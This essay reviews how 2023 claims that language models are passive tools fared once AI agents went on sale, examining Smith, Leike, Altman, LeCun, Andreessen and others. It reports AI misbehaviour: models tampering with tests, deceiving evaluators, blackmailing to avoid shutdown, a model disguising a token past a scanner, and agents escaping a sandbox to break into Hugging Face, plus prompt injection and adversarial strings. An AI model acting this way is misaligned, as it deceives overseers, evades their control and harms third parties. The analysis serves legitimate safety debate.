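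The best evidence for OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT made people pay attention. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, from April 2023, argued that firsthand experience of the tools helped people join the discussion more effectively. That spring, the Center for AI Safety reported a YouGov poll in which 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, and a Monmouth poll in which 55 per cent supported a federal agency to regulate it. Without earlier figures, the polls can't show how much ChatGPT changed people's minds. But it's hard to imagine people taking so much interest in a system that OpenAI hadn't released.

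Release also revealed faults while they could still do little harm. Bing's chatbot insulted journalists, and Auto-GPT mostly wasted its users' money. A company that developed agents privately until they worked well might have first discovered some of the same problems in a much more capable system.

Lessons from chat may not apply to agents, though. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Models that had learned to refuse requests in chat complied more often once they had tools, and developers could not have discovered this from a chatbot without tools.

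Critics' main charge is that releasing ChatGPT drew in money and competitors. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes the letter's claim that AI developers were "locked in an out-of-control race". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also expressed concern about a race that would leave no time for safety precautions. In February 2023 it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, and wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how anyone could tell when that had happened.

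Interest moved quickly from chat to agents. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the agent project Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) on 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune quoted another investor who saw "an exciting opportunity" in autonomous agents.

Some of what followed ChatGPT's release would have happened anyway. By then, GPT-4 had already finished training and OpenAI was talking about adding WebGPT's ability to look things up. ChatGPT's success can't have caused either, and it probably brought plugins forward only a little. It is more likely to have sped up the arrival of the agents of 2025, because companies had more than two years to spend the money it attracted. Nobody can say by how much, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

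The Decoder notes in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that the gradual approach also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to release ChatGPT even if the safety argument had been weak, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Anthropic faces the same difficulty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes a leading company with good safety practices will lead its competitors to adopt the same standards. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a leader's rivals copy its racing as well as its standards, which isn't worth it if the standards are too low.

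Releasing chat first probably gave the public more warning than a sudden launch of agents would have. The evidence that it gave anyone more time overall is much weaker, and the investment it attracted may well have left researchers with less time.

### Amodei asks for "an extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing down to gain time, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if researchers used it to work on alignment.

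Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that the models of that period could not act as agents "in any coherent way" and were not capable of much deception or cyberattack. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks current models offer much more worth studying.

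If Amodei is right, the years of chat did little to make agents safe, however much they helped the public get used to AI. That would count against OpenAI's view that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. But he probably overstates the point, because researchers with more time could have followed up on the WebGPT team's Wikipedia scenario, the prompt injection that plugin testers found, or GPT-4's deception in a simulation.

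He wants employee-like access for outside evaluators, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He isn't asking companies to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

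By November, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei had set the length of one part of the plan at 14 days. For that long after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future AI systems more capable. He calls this an experiment and a "first small step".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14-day waits so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI systems are improving themselves, the most dangerous capabilities are still six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than the time between the releases of ChatGPT and its plugins. Anthropic would have to train 26 frontier models in a row to gain a year from such waits alone.

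## How did the people who made these claims respond once agents were on sale?

By early 2026, anyone with a paid subscription could give a language model a task and leave it running. People who had called such models harmless three years earlier could revise the claim openly, limit it to the chatbots of the time, find new reasons for the same conclusion, or say nothing. Noah Smith, who had argued in March 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race, revised his claim most fully.

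### Smith's wrong word

On 13 February, Smith (2026) argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that AI had put humanity's destiny mostly out of human hands. Readers asked what had changed his mind, and he replied a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Smith, 2026) that he had become much more worried than in 2023 that AI would kill people. He also said that his rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood. He had always expected something cleverer than people to take over eventually, but that week he found the prospect depressing.

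Smith thinks his old essay was probably right about the models of early 2023, but he regrets writing "LLMs" instead of "chatbots". He says "chatbots" would still have been correct, because a chatbot is a kind of user interface and the language model behind it has many other uses. He missed that computer code is also a language. Models learn it more easily than most languages because a computer can check whether a program works, and a model in a loop can write and run whole programs from a short request, which programmers call vibe-coding. Smith says this needed technical advances that came after his essay, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but that he probably should have seen it coming.

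Changing the word fixes most of the 2023 essay, but Smith had also concluded that no plausible path led from language models to extinction "even if they gained autonomy". That was a claim about agents, so it was wrong by his present standards whichever word he used. About two weeks after the essay came out, OpenAI announced a product built on the idea he had missed, a ChatGPT tool that ran the model's own programs.

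Smith now also worries that AI could cause hunger. Nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it soon. An AI could then stop the machines with a malicious update when few people still knew how to repair the code. To show that such skills can fade, he cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about what they had just done. He doesn't rank this danger first, because many companies make AI and people could probably use another model to repair the damage.

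Smith ranks bioterrorism first. In 2023 he had set it aside because a chatbot could only repeat published instructions. In his new scenario, a terrorist gets round an AI's safeguards and has it design viruses and break into automated laboratories to produce them. Smith says he doesn't know whether this is possible and intends to ask biologists. He has already asked GPT-5.2. Its answer was that automation doesn't remove the biological obstacles, that new viruses still need testing, and that a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely but "not negligible", with extinction less likely still.

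Smith has also become less confident that people will restrain AI. He expects competition to make human supervision too expensive to keep in fields where data are plentiful, a computer can check the results, and nothing physical slows the work down.

He still doubts that robots will exterminate anyone soon. Robotics is crude, so AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years, and he thinks it would also need a much longer memory to survive without them. He expects an AI clever enough to overcome these limits to see that it is better off living peacefully with humans. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, but this is weak evidence about an AI, which is neither a person nor a society.

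### Why obedience worries him

Smith raised his estimate of the risk in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira (Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). In December 2025 he had told Shapira that the risk of extinction was 0.1 per cent, and he thought he might have said 1 per cent for the collapse of civilisation. He now gave about 10 per cent for either one, as a result of people using powerful agents. The "10x" in the title compares this with the 1 per cent.

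The new figure probably reflects Smith's own alarm, but it is poor evidence of how alarmed other people should be. Smith had put the question to several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5 per cent, and he argued with them until the estimates reached 10 per cent. He also remembered a 2023 survey in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and 10 per cent.

He explained that he had expected agents to start straying from their instructions by the time they were powerful enough to be dangerous, which would put people on their guard. Then he watched agents work for long stretches on exactly what someone had asked for. He now expects AI to go through three stages, chatbot, genie and god, and he fears the genie most because it will grant a murderer's wish. When Shapira asked whether agency was what he had failed to see in 2023, he said yes.

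In 2023 Smith found it reassuring that a language model acts only when a person tells it to. The agents he describes in 2026 also wait for a person's instruction, and can then spend hours carrying it out.

He therefore welcomes news that an agent has misbehaved, because a disobedient agent might refuse to help a terrorist, and a small accident may frighten governments into acting before a large one. The second reason is better. The OpenAI model that disguised a token to get it past a scanner broke a rule to finish its task, and that kind of disobedience does not protect against a user who assigns a harmful task.

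### Leike's new grounds for optimism

Jan Leike was hopeful in 2022 partly because language models did not come out of training pursuing goals of their own. He later moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He no longer relies on the models' lack of goals. He writes that reinforcement learning has become "a much bigger deal" since 2022, and that nobody could have known in advance whether models would stay aligned through so much of it, since some theories predicted that they would become deceptive agents.

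For a while the theories seemed to be right. Leike lists problems with early models that had received a lot of this training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the tests for its code, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and its successor o3 "lies a lot". In a test, most of them would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were more deceptive than any model Anthropic had previously recorded, although the company corrected most of this before release. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

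He changed his mind because of a test called automated auditing, which involves three models. The first is given a scenario, for instance that the model under test is a shopping assistant on a criminal website, or that it will be shut down unless it harms people. The first model then tries to get the second, the one under test, to misbehave, and a third reads the exchange and scores it. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far better behaved than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's remedies were simple: it added some training examples and practice prompts aimed at misbehaviour by agents, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate "went to essentially 0".

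Leike takes seriously the possibility that a model scores well because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the network to estimate how much this affected the results. They also found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. If that suspicion had been preventing bad behavior, the model should then have behaved worse, but it behaved better. Leike concludes that awareness of being tested plays a fairly small part in the results, at least for Anthropic's models.

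That answers one objection well, but another is that Anthropic used the audit to decide which remedies to keep. A school that chooses lessons by how much they raise scores on one exam will see scores rise faster than pupils' knowledge. Leike calls the audit "very imperfect" but also the best measure available.

He acknowledges that much work remains. He says that once people can no longer understand what the models do, developers will be using a test they can neither inspect nor fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and made little progress. In a footnote, he adds that it would be "pretty easy" to train an evil Claude that was just as clever, because the simple remedies that improve a model's behavior can also be used to make it worse.

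Leike's plan is still the one he helped write at OpenAI in 2022, to build a model that does alignment research and let it solve the rest. He thinks such a model is "in sight" because Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. A commenter on the post objects that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to notice them. Leike's March 2023 warning about correlated failures also applies here.

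Events since January have given reason to doubt his confidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that Anthropic had also had incidents like OpenAI's, though smaller. On 10 October the critic Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, drew attention to a New York Times report of an incident with Anthropic's agents that he considered "fairly serious". *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compares them to cars with defective brakes.

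None of this directly contradicts Leike's figures, because they come from staged scenarios and from the models of 2025. But a very low rate can still produce frequent incidents. An agent that seriously misbehaves in one run out of 100,000 will do so about ten times a day if customers start a million runs daily.

### Altman and the word "tool"

Sam Altman told ABC News in March 2023 that GPT-4 waited for someone to give it an input and was very much in human control. OpenAI later described its products differently to customers, though Altman never announced that he had changed his mind. In January 2025 the company advertised Operator as a step beyond the "passive tool", and that July it sold ChatGPT agent with a warning about hidden instructions on web pages.

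A year later, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed-off environment where the company was testing how well they could hack. According to Hindustan Times, they allegedly found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They worked out that the AI company Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in and took information that raised their scores. The agents had in a sense waited for an input, since people at OpenAI had started the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

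Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow down on 12 September 2026, the day it was published. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes his post, in which he said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The next day he wrote that he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that companies needn't wait for them or for the antitrust exemption Amodei wanted so that competitors could legally coordinate. He hoped for shared standards on "misalignment, monitoring, and safety".

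Anyone who asks for standards on misalignment accepts that a model may act against its developer's wishes. The 2023 description of a tool did not include that possibility, but Altman did tell the Senate that year that he feared the industry would do the world significant harm, so he could fairly claim to have been worried all along. In the posts that The Indian Express quotes, however, he doesn't say whether "a tool, not a creature" still describes what his company sells.

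### LeCun: dangerous in April, no concerns in October

Yann LeCun called language models "reactive" in February 2023 but never concluded from this that they were safe. Once agents were on sale, he criticized the technology again in a lecture on 1 April 2026, complaining that everyone was talking about systems that act in the world, but almost none of those systems could predict the results of their actions. "In fact, it might be dangerous," he said, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

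LeCun wants a world model, a system that predicts how an action would change the present state of the world. An agent could use one to predict the results of several actions and choose the action with the best result. He has left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion. He therefore has a commercial reason to criticize agents built on language models.

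By the autumn, journalists were asking LeCun about Hugging Face. He told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, blaming sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called Amodei "deluded". In Seoul on 12 October, he dismissed the idea of AI taking over as science fiction and said current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. The Korean-language news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also reports him saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

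LeCun's statements in April and October conflict less than they seem to, because the first was about clumsy actions with bad consequences and the second was about whether machines would seize power. The Decoder reports a debate in which he argued that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models can't truly plan. By that argument, today's agents may cause accidents but can't seize power. His remark in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers is harder to reconcile with his earlier description of the same models as "intrinsically unsafe".

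He is also only partly right that the agents did what they were asked. They pursued the goal OpenAI had set, and stronger containment would have kept them inside the test environment. But OpenAI had also intended them to stay there, so by leaving they did more than follow instructions.

LeCun has conceded a little about what the models can do. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris earlier in 2026, he said AI was a way of spreading human knowledge but for now didn't produce new knowledge (Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). In Seoul he made an exception for mathematics and for software development, which is what most agents on sale do best.

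### Andreessen: the bot that doesn't complain

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that AI had no goals and would not come to life any more than a toaster would. Agents do little to undermine his argument, which never depended on AI staying passive, and he has become one of their keenest promoters. His firm a16z's summary of an April 2026 interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), lists coding agents among the breakthroughs he discussed. It also gives his view that change will come more slowly than utopians and doomers expect, because eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt. The firm has invested in Cognition, which makes a coding agent.

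The following month Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the programmer of the future would oversee "an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile account, quotes him as saying that a graphic designer gets annoyed when a client rejects two weeks of work, while a bot cheerfully starts again and never gets sick or complains to the personnel department. In 2023 he had argued that AI wouldn't kill anyone because it has no inner life, and he now treated the same lack as a reason it makes a good employee. He doesn't seem to have asked whether a thousand bots without feelings could still break into someone's computer together.

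### Agents that plan in English

Other writers had welcomed agents from the start because people would be able to read their plans. Seth Herd was both frightened and encouraged when Auto-GPT appeared in April 2023. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (Herd, 2023), he called the news "absolutely bone-chilling" and predicted an internet full of bots within a year. But he also expected "incredibly easy interpretability, because these systems think in English". Anyone could open ChaosGPT's log and read its plans for destroying humanity. Herd added that people could still give an agent a bad goal, and that an agent with a good goal could stop pursuing it while working on subtasks or drift away from it as the agent learned.

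Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, developed the idea into a full argument in the same year. Their example was Smallville, a simulated town in which GPT-3.5 controlled each inhabitant. Ordinary software kept a file of everything a character had seen, along with its goals and plans. The file was in English, so anyone could read what the character intended to do. Each day the software picked out the important memories, and the language model used them to write a plan. One character started the day wanting to run for local office, and by evening the other characters were discussing his chances.

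Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared such agents with older ones that developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. One team had wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the red brick upside down. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks, and its language model interprets that instruction as excluding flipping one over. Other agents, rewarded for opening chests, had learned to hoard keys, whereas a language agent has information about what keys are for. Because a language agent plans in English, people or simpler AI systems can spot a dangerous plan and stop it.

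They then estimated how much all this would reduce the risk of catastrophe from an AGI that people could not control. They took four probabilities from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before it. In the table, $p_1$ is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, $p_2$ that some system encounters a situation in which it seeks power, and $p_3$ that it succeeds in permanently disempowering humanity. They left the fourth, that this would be an existential catastrophe, at 0.95. The last two rows show a variation in which they counted only the benefit of readable plans and applied it to $p_3$.

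| Assumption | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 9.9% |
| Language agents help a great deal | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 0.05% |
| Language agents help modestly | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Only readable plans help, a great deal | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| Only readable plans help, modestly | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 4.9% |

The last two rows matter because reinforcement learning on agents' tasks has since removed much of the contrast with older agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with a test instead of fixing the program, it did what the robot had done with the brick, even though it surely "knew", in the philosophers' sense, that this wasn't what the user meant.

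Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also argued that a language model couldn't secretly steer an agent, because nobody would tell it that its output was controlling one. But today the model's input usually begins with a description of the tools it can use.

The case for readable plans has held up better. The OpenAI model that disguised a token had written down its purpose in plain English, although the scanner checked only its actions. Leike reports that Claude now does most of the transcript reading at Anthropic. This is close to the two philosophers' suggestion that GPT-4 could check the plans of a cleverer successor.

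Still, the reasons a model gives may not explain why it acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed a 2023 experiment by Turpin and co-authors in which a hint in the prompt swayed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards an answer. The models gave plausible reasons for that answer without mentioning the hint. The philosophers weren't much troubled, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and partly because they assumed nobody would give agents biased prompts. That assumption has held up poorly, because a prompt injection is a biased prompt planted on purpose. Anthropic's work on test awareness also suggests that reading a model's output isn't always enough, since the researchers looked inside the network to find out how much that awareness mattered.

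Readable reasoning could also become less honest. Evan Hubinger's argument about detectors implies that developers who penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may teach it to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's researchers also run more agents than they can follow, so another model must read most of what the agents write, and that model may share the agents' blind spots.

Herd has come to put less weight on readability. In a later comment on his post, written after reasoning models such as o1 appeared, he admitted that agents had developed more slowly than he expected. Step-by-step reasoning hadn't worked well until developers trained models specifically for it, and agents had struggled with web pages until they could see them as images. In retrospect, he wrote, the biggest advantage of agents built on language models was that developers train these models to follow instructions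 as the user intended. An agent whose main goal is to follow instructions should also accept correction. A year or so later, Smith compared this obedience to a genie's.

### One open revision among six

The table sorts the six people who have said something since agents went on sale, or since they first appeared in Herd's case.

| Person | Earlier view | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith | Language models can only talk | Open revision, with some narrowing to "chatbots" |
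| Jan Leike | Language models have no goals of their own out of the box | Same conclusion, new reasons |
| Sam Altman | GPT-4 is a tool in human control | Silence about the phrase, but a new policy |
| Yann LeCun | Language models are reactive, and not safe | Same view of the technology, less worry about its safety |
| Marc Andreessen | AI has no goals and isn't alive | Silence about the argument, same conclusion |
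| Seth Herd | Agents will be easy to read | Same conclusion, new reasons |

One open revision among six cases is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. Smith's readers wrote to ask him, and he has a newsletter in which to answer. Shapira invited him because such a change was so rare. Thousands of people must have told a friend or an online forum in 2023 that ChatGPT was only autocomplete. No interviewer will ask them about it, and those who quietly changed their minds left no record.

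Money also affects who speaks and what they can comfortably say. Altman and Leike work for companies that sell agents, Andreessen invests in one, and LeCun is building a rival technology. That doesn't make them wrong, and Leike publishes evidence against his own side. But Altman would have more to lose by saying that his product is no longer just a tool than Smith did by admitting his mistake.

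## Were the claims about the products of the day or about the technology?

In early March 2023, the claim that language models don't act could have meant that the products then on sale took no actions, that language models can't act whatever anyone builds around them, or that they won't act as long as developers don't give them the means. Smith regretted in 2026 that he had written "LLMs" instead of "chatbots", because "LLMs" made his claim about the technology rather than the products of the day.

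The table shows what would refute each version of the claim and how well it has held up.

| Reading | What would refute it | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Time-indexed: no language-model product on sale in early March 2023 acts | A product on sale at that time that did | Nearly true, though Bing's chatbot could search the web |
| Structural: nothing that contains a language model can act | One such system at any time, even in a laboratory | False since at least December 2021, because of WebGPT |
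| Conditional: a language model acts only if somebody connects it to other software | A model that acted without any such connection | Still true |

A claim about the products available at a given time doesn't become false when later products differ. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, but a claim about the products available on 1 March could still be true.

WebGPT's model only wrote commands, which ordinary software carried out, and the same is true of the agents of 2026. Someone could defend the structural claim on that basis, but the claim would then cover only the model, and the product as a whole could still lose a customer's money by sending it to the wrong account.

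The three versions can be written in logical notation. Let $S$ be the set of systems that anyone could build with a language model, and $S_t$ the set of products on sale at time $t$. $A(s)$ means that system $s$ acts, and $C(s)$ means that somebody has connected its model to software that carries out the model's output.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Time-indexed:}\quad & \forall s \in S_t,\ \neg A(s)\\
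\text{Structural:}\quad & \forall s \in S,\ \neg A(s)\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & \forall s \in S,\ A(s) \Rightarrow C(s)
\end{aligned}$$

If language models are inherently passive, products built on them will be passive on every date, but a product can be passive on a given date even if the technology isn't. ChatGPT took no actions in its first months. People would have seen the same thing whether language models could never act or OpenAI simply hadn't connected this one to anything yet.

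### Today's homework and next year's law

A parent deciding whether a child may use ChatGPT for homework this afternoon can rely on a claim about the chatbots of the day. A senator drafting a law that takes effect in two years needs a claim about the technology itself, or a conditional claim with some reason to think the condition will last. Without that reason, the senator can't infer from a conditional claim that chatbots will be safe when the law takes effect.

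In March 2023, a reader commenting on Smith's essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, made a conditional claim of this kind. The reader wrote that even an AGI running in a loop wouldn't pay its own cloud computing bill, so somebody would turn it off. This is reassuring only if nobody else wants to pay, and companies such as OpenAI have turned out to be willing.

### Four claims from 2023

Sam Altman told ABC News that GPT-4 "waits for someone to give it an input". Every language model needs an input, because the network computes nothing until software supplies some text. The word "someone" described ChatGPT, where a person had to type that text. A timer can also supply it, so the reassuring claim that the model waits for a person could go out of date.

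Altman seems to have meant the products of the day. In the same interview he said it was important to "find the edges while the stakes are relatively low", and that it would be much worse to develop AI in secret and then release a "GPT-7" all at once. Both remarks assume that the stakes will rise. But Good Morning America presented his sentence as a reply to the science-fiction fear of an AI takeover. That introduction is in the journalists' words, so they may have been the ones who applied a sentence about GPT-4 to a fear about later machines.

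Christina Montgomery of IBM made a claim about the systems of the day. She told senators at the May 2023 hearing that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Her claim would be false only if a system was out of control that day. But she used it to support a policy that would last for years, having said in the previous sentence that there was no need to "slam the brakes on innovation".

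Noah Smith's essay *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* makes all three kinds of claim. He wrote that persuading humanity to destroy itself would take an autonomy that language models "currently" lacked, which is time-indexed. His statement "LLMs just talk like a human. That's all they do" sounds structural. His remark that they can't connect to a bank "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do" is conditional. A reader could take the essay in any of these ways, but its title supports the structural reading because it is about the technology and in the future tense.

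The conditional claim failed mainly because of the word "exactly", since a model that can operate a computer through its screen needs no special training to open a bank's website. The claim might have held if Smith had named the general ability to use software.

Marc Andreessen's claim was about the technology itself. Fortune quotes him as saying that AI doesn't have goals "because it's not alive". No product could refute this, since an agent that breaks into a company's servers isn't alive either. For the same reason, the claim can be true and still not help anyone predict whether an agent will break in.

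### The conditional reading was available in 2021

People could have seen the difference between the chatbots of the day and what the technology allowed before later products made it obvious. In March 2021, two years before plugins, Kenton and colleagues pointed out that "one could connect the outputs of the language agent to physical actuators", meaning motors and other machinery. They mentioned this in only one sentence and still distinguished systems that talk from systems that act, because they thought text-only systems had risks of their own.

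Nothing suggests that Altman or Smith had read the paper, but neither needed to. Smith stated the condition himself in his sentence about the bank, and Altman ran the company that had connected WebGPT to the web.

Kenton and colleagues also mentioned Armstrong and co-authors' worry that a clever enough system might manipulate people into giving it new ways to act. The broad conditional claim would still be true in that case, since somebody would have made the connection, but it would no longer be reassuring.

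Narrower conditional claims can turn out false. In 2026 OpenAI gave its long-running model tools and tried to block outside access, but the model found a weakness and uploaded its result to GitHub. The incident disproved the claim that "it can't reach the public internet unless its developers allow it," though the broader claim that "it can't act unless somebody connects it to something" is still true.

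### A right answer, but to which question?

People who claimed only that the chatbots of the day were safe were often responding to alarm about those products, and they were often right. Smith wrote his essay for anyone with a "nagging worry" that a superior intelligence was about to wipe out everything they loved. Even readers who disliked the essay agreed with him about current models. One wrote that language models "can't end humanity, no", and another doubted that any serious thinker about AI safety was worried about the current generation.

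Claims about existing products also have the advantage that people can check them. In March 2023 anyone with an account could see that ChatGPT didn't send emails, but nobody could check a forecast about 2026. Smith believes in general that exaggerated risks distract society from real ones, but he added that he wasn't concerned about this with AI because so few people thought chatbots would kill everyone.

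His critics complained that he was using facts about current models to dismiss worries about later ones. "Are we only supposed to worry about it after we've invented it?" one asked. Another observed that people had often argued AGI was far off because AI couldn't do some particular thing, and that AI had since done many of those things. This is a fair warning, although people may remember the predictions that failed better than the ones that held.

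A reply in the discussion, apparently Smith's own because it refers to "my whole argument here", says that language models are "qualitatively different from AGI" and so aren't an early stage of it. If so, we could learn little about AGI from their present harmlessness, but they wouldn't be leading to it. Another reader objected that Smith had allowed in the essay that engineers might one day combine many AI programs into an AGI. If a language model could be one of those programs, the reader asked, how could it not be a step towards AGI?

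Several readers gave examples. One described a dishwashing robot in which a camera takes a picture, software turns it into words, a language model suggests the next movement, and motors carry it out. Another pointed to PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots that Google had described two days earlier. This second reader admitted that such systems mostly followed orders, but thought it wasn't hard to imagine them becoming autonomous "with a little more work".

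The complaint applies less well to Altman. When Senator Blumenthal asked him about jobs "in the long term", Altman said that the effect would be significant but hard to predict, and that future jobs would be better. He then called GPT-4 a tool and not a creature, which describes the present although the question was about the future. But when Blumenthal let him respond to Marcus's remark about Altman's worst fear, he agreed that "when we get to very powerful systems, the landscape will change". He had also suggested in his opening statement that the government might license models above a certain level of capability. He would have had little reason to suggest this if he thought GPT-4's successors would be as harmless as GPT-4.

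### Carlini and GPT-2

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, has described making a similar mistake. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner in San Francisco, where OpenAI had invited academics and people from industry to discuss what GPT-2 might lead to. He intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was basically right, because GPT-2 harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons", which he considers worse than being wrong for the right ones. He says GPT-2 was harmless only because it was a "bumbling incompetent fool", and that the people who worried about later models had been right to worry.

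The reason for calling a model harmless determines when that claim might stop being true. If the model is harmless because it has no tools, people should pay attention when somebody gives it tools, but if it is harmless because it is incompetent, they should pay attention when it improves. GPT-2's safety fairly clearly didn't depend on a lack of tools after November 2019, because anybody could then download the full model and connect it to whatever they liked.

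The chatbots of early 2023 lacked both tools and competence. People who credited passivity for their safety were right that ChatGPT wouldn't take over a bank, but Auto-GPT, which gave GPT-4 tools that spring, accomplished very little and would probably have failed at it too. The lack of tools was therefore only part of what made these models harmless, and probably not the larger part.

Carlini also explains how a model's incompetence can be dangerous. A weak model harms few people while nobody relies on it. But because models are cheap and don't complain, he expects companies to use them for jobs they can't do well. He says landlords and employers already use models to screen tenants and job applicants, and people wrongly rejected may have no way to find out why.

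He expects criminals to deliberately exploit models' weaknesses once models can take actions. In his example, a bank uses a language model to approve business loans. Someone finds a string of nonsense characters that makes the model approve a loan, adds it to obviously fraudulent applications, and gets thousands of loans for a few million dollars each. The model has no goals and only responds to the applications it receives, but the bank's decision to act on its answers causes harm.

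### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, or tricking people by email into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. A phishing email may just say that a project is due and link to the details. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model writing the email has no access to it, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

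They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, like the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses that companies already use against phishing. They also think safety testers should find out how much of an attack a model can now automate, so that defenders get some warning, and should stop asking whether it can be misused, because any model can be.

If they are right, "language models are safe because they are passive" is incomplete as a claim about the technology. Whether a model is passive depends on the product, and so does much of what makes a passive model dangerous or harmless. They suggest that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were. A company could then decide whether to release a model by testing it, and everyone would know whom to blame if the model's safety guarantees failed.

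Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anybody does with it, such as sexual images of children. Their argument relies on the model having little information about its surroundings, and a 2024 chatbot had less than an agent that reads its user's email. An attacker can still hide the purpose of a request, but an agent working for an honest user may have a good deal of information about the situation.

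In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the way people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The behavior of OpenAI's long-running model supports this, because it often kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had stopped. Part of the added risk therefore came from the model, so a useful reassurance has to cover both the model and the product around it.

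### How to read a reassurance

Anyone who hears that an AI system is safe because it can't do something could ask four questions:

1. Is the claim about a particular product, a model or AI in general?
2. What ability is missing, and which kinds of harm require it?
3. Is it missing for now, by nature, or because somebody is withholding it?
4. What would end the protection, who could bring that about, and has it already happened?

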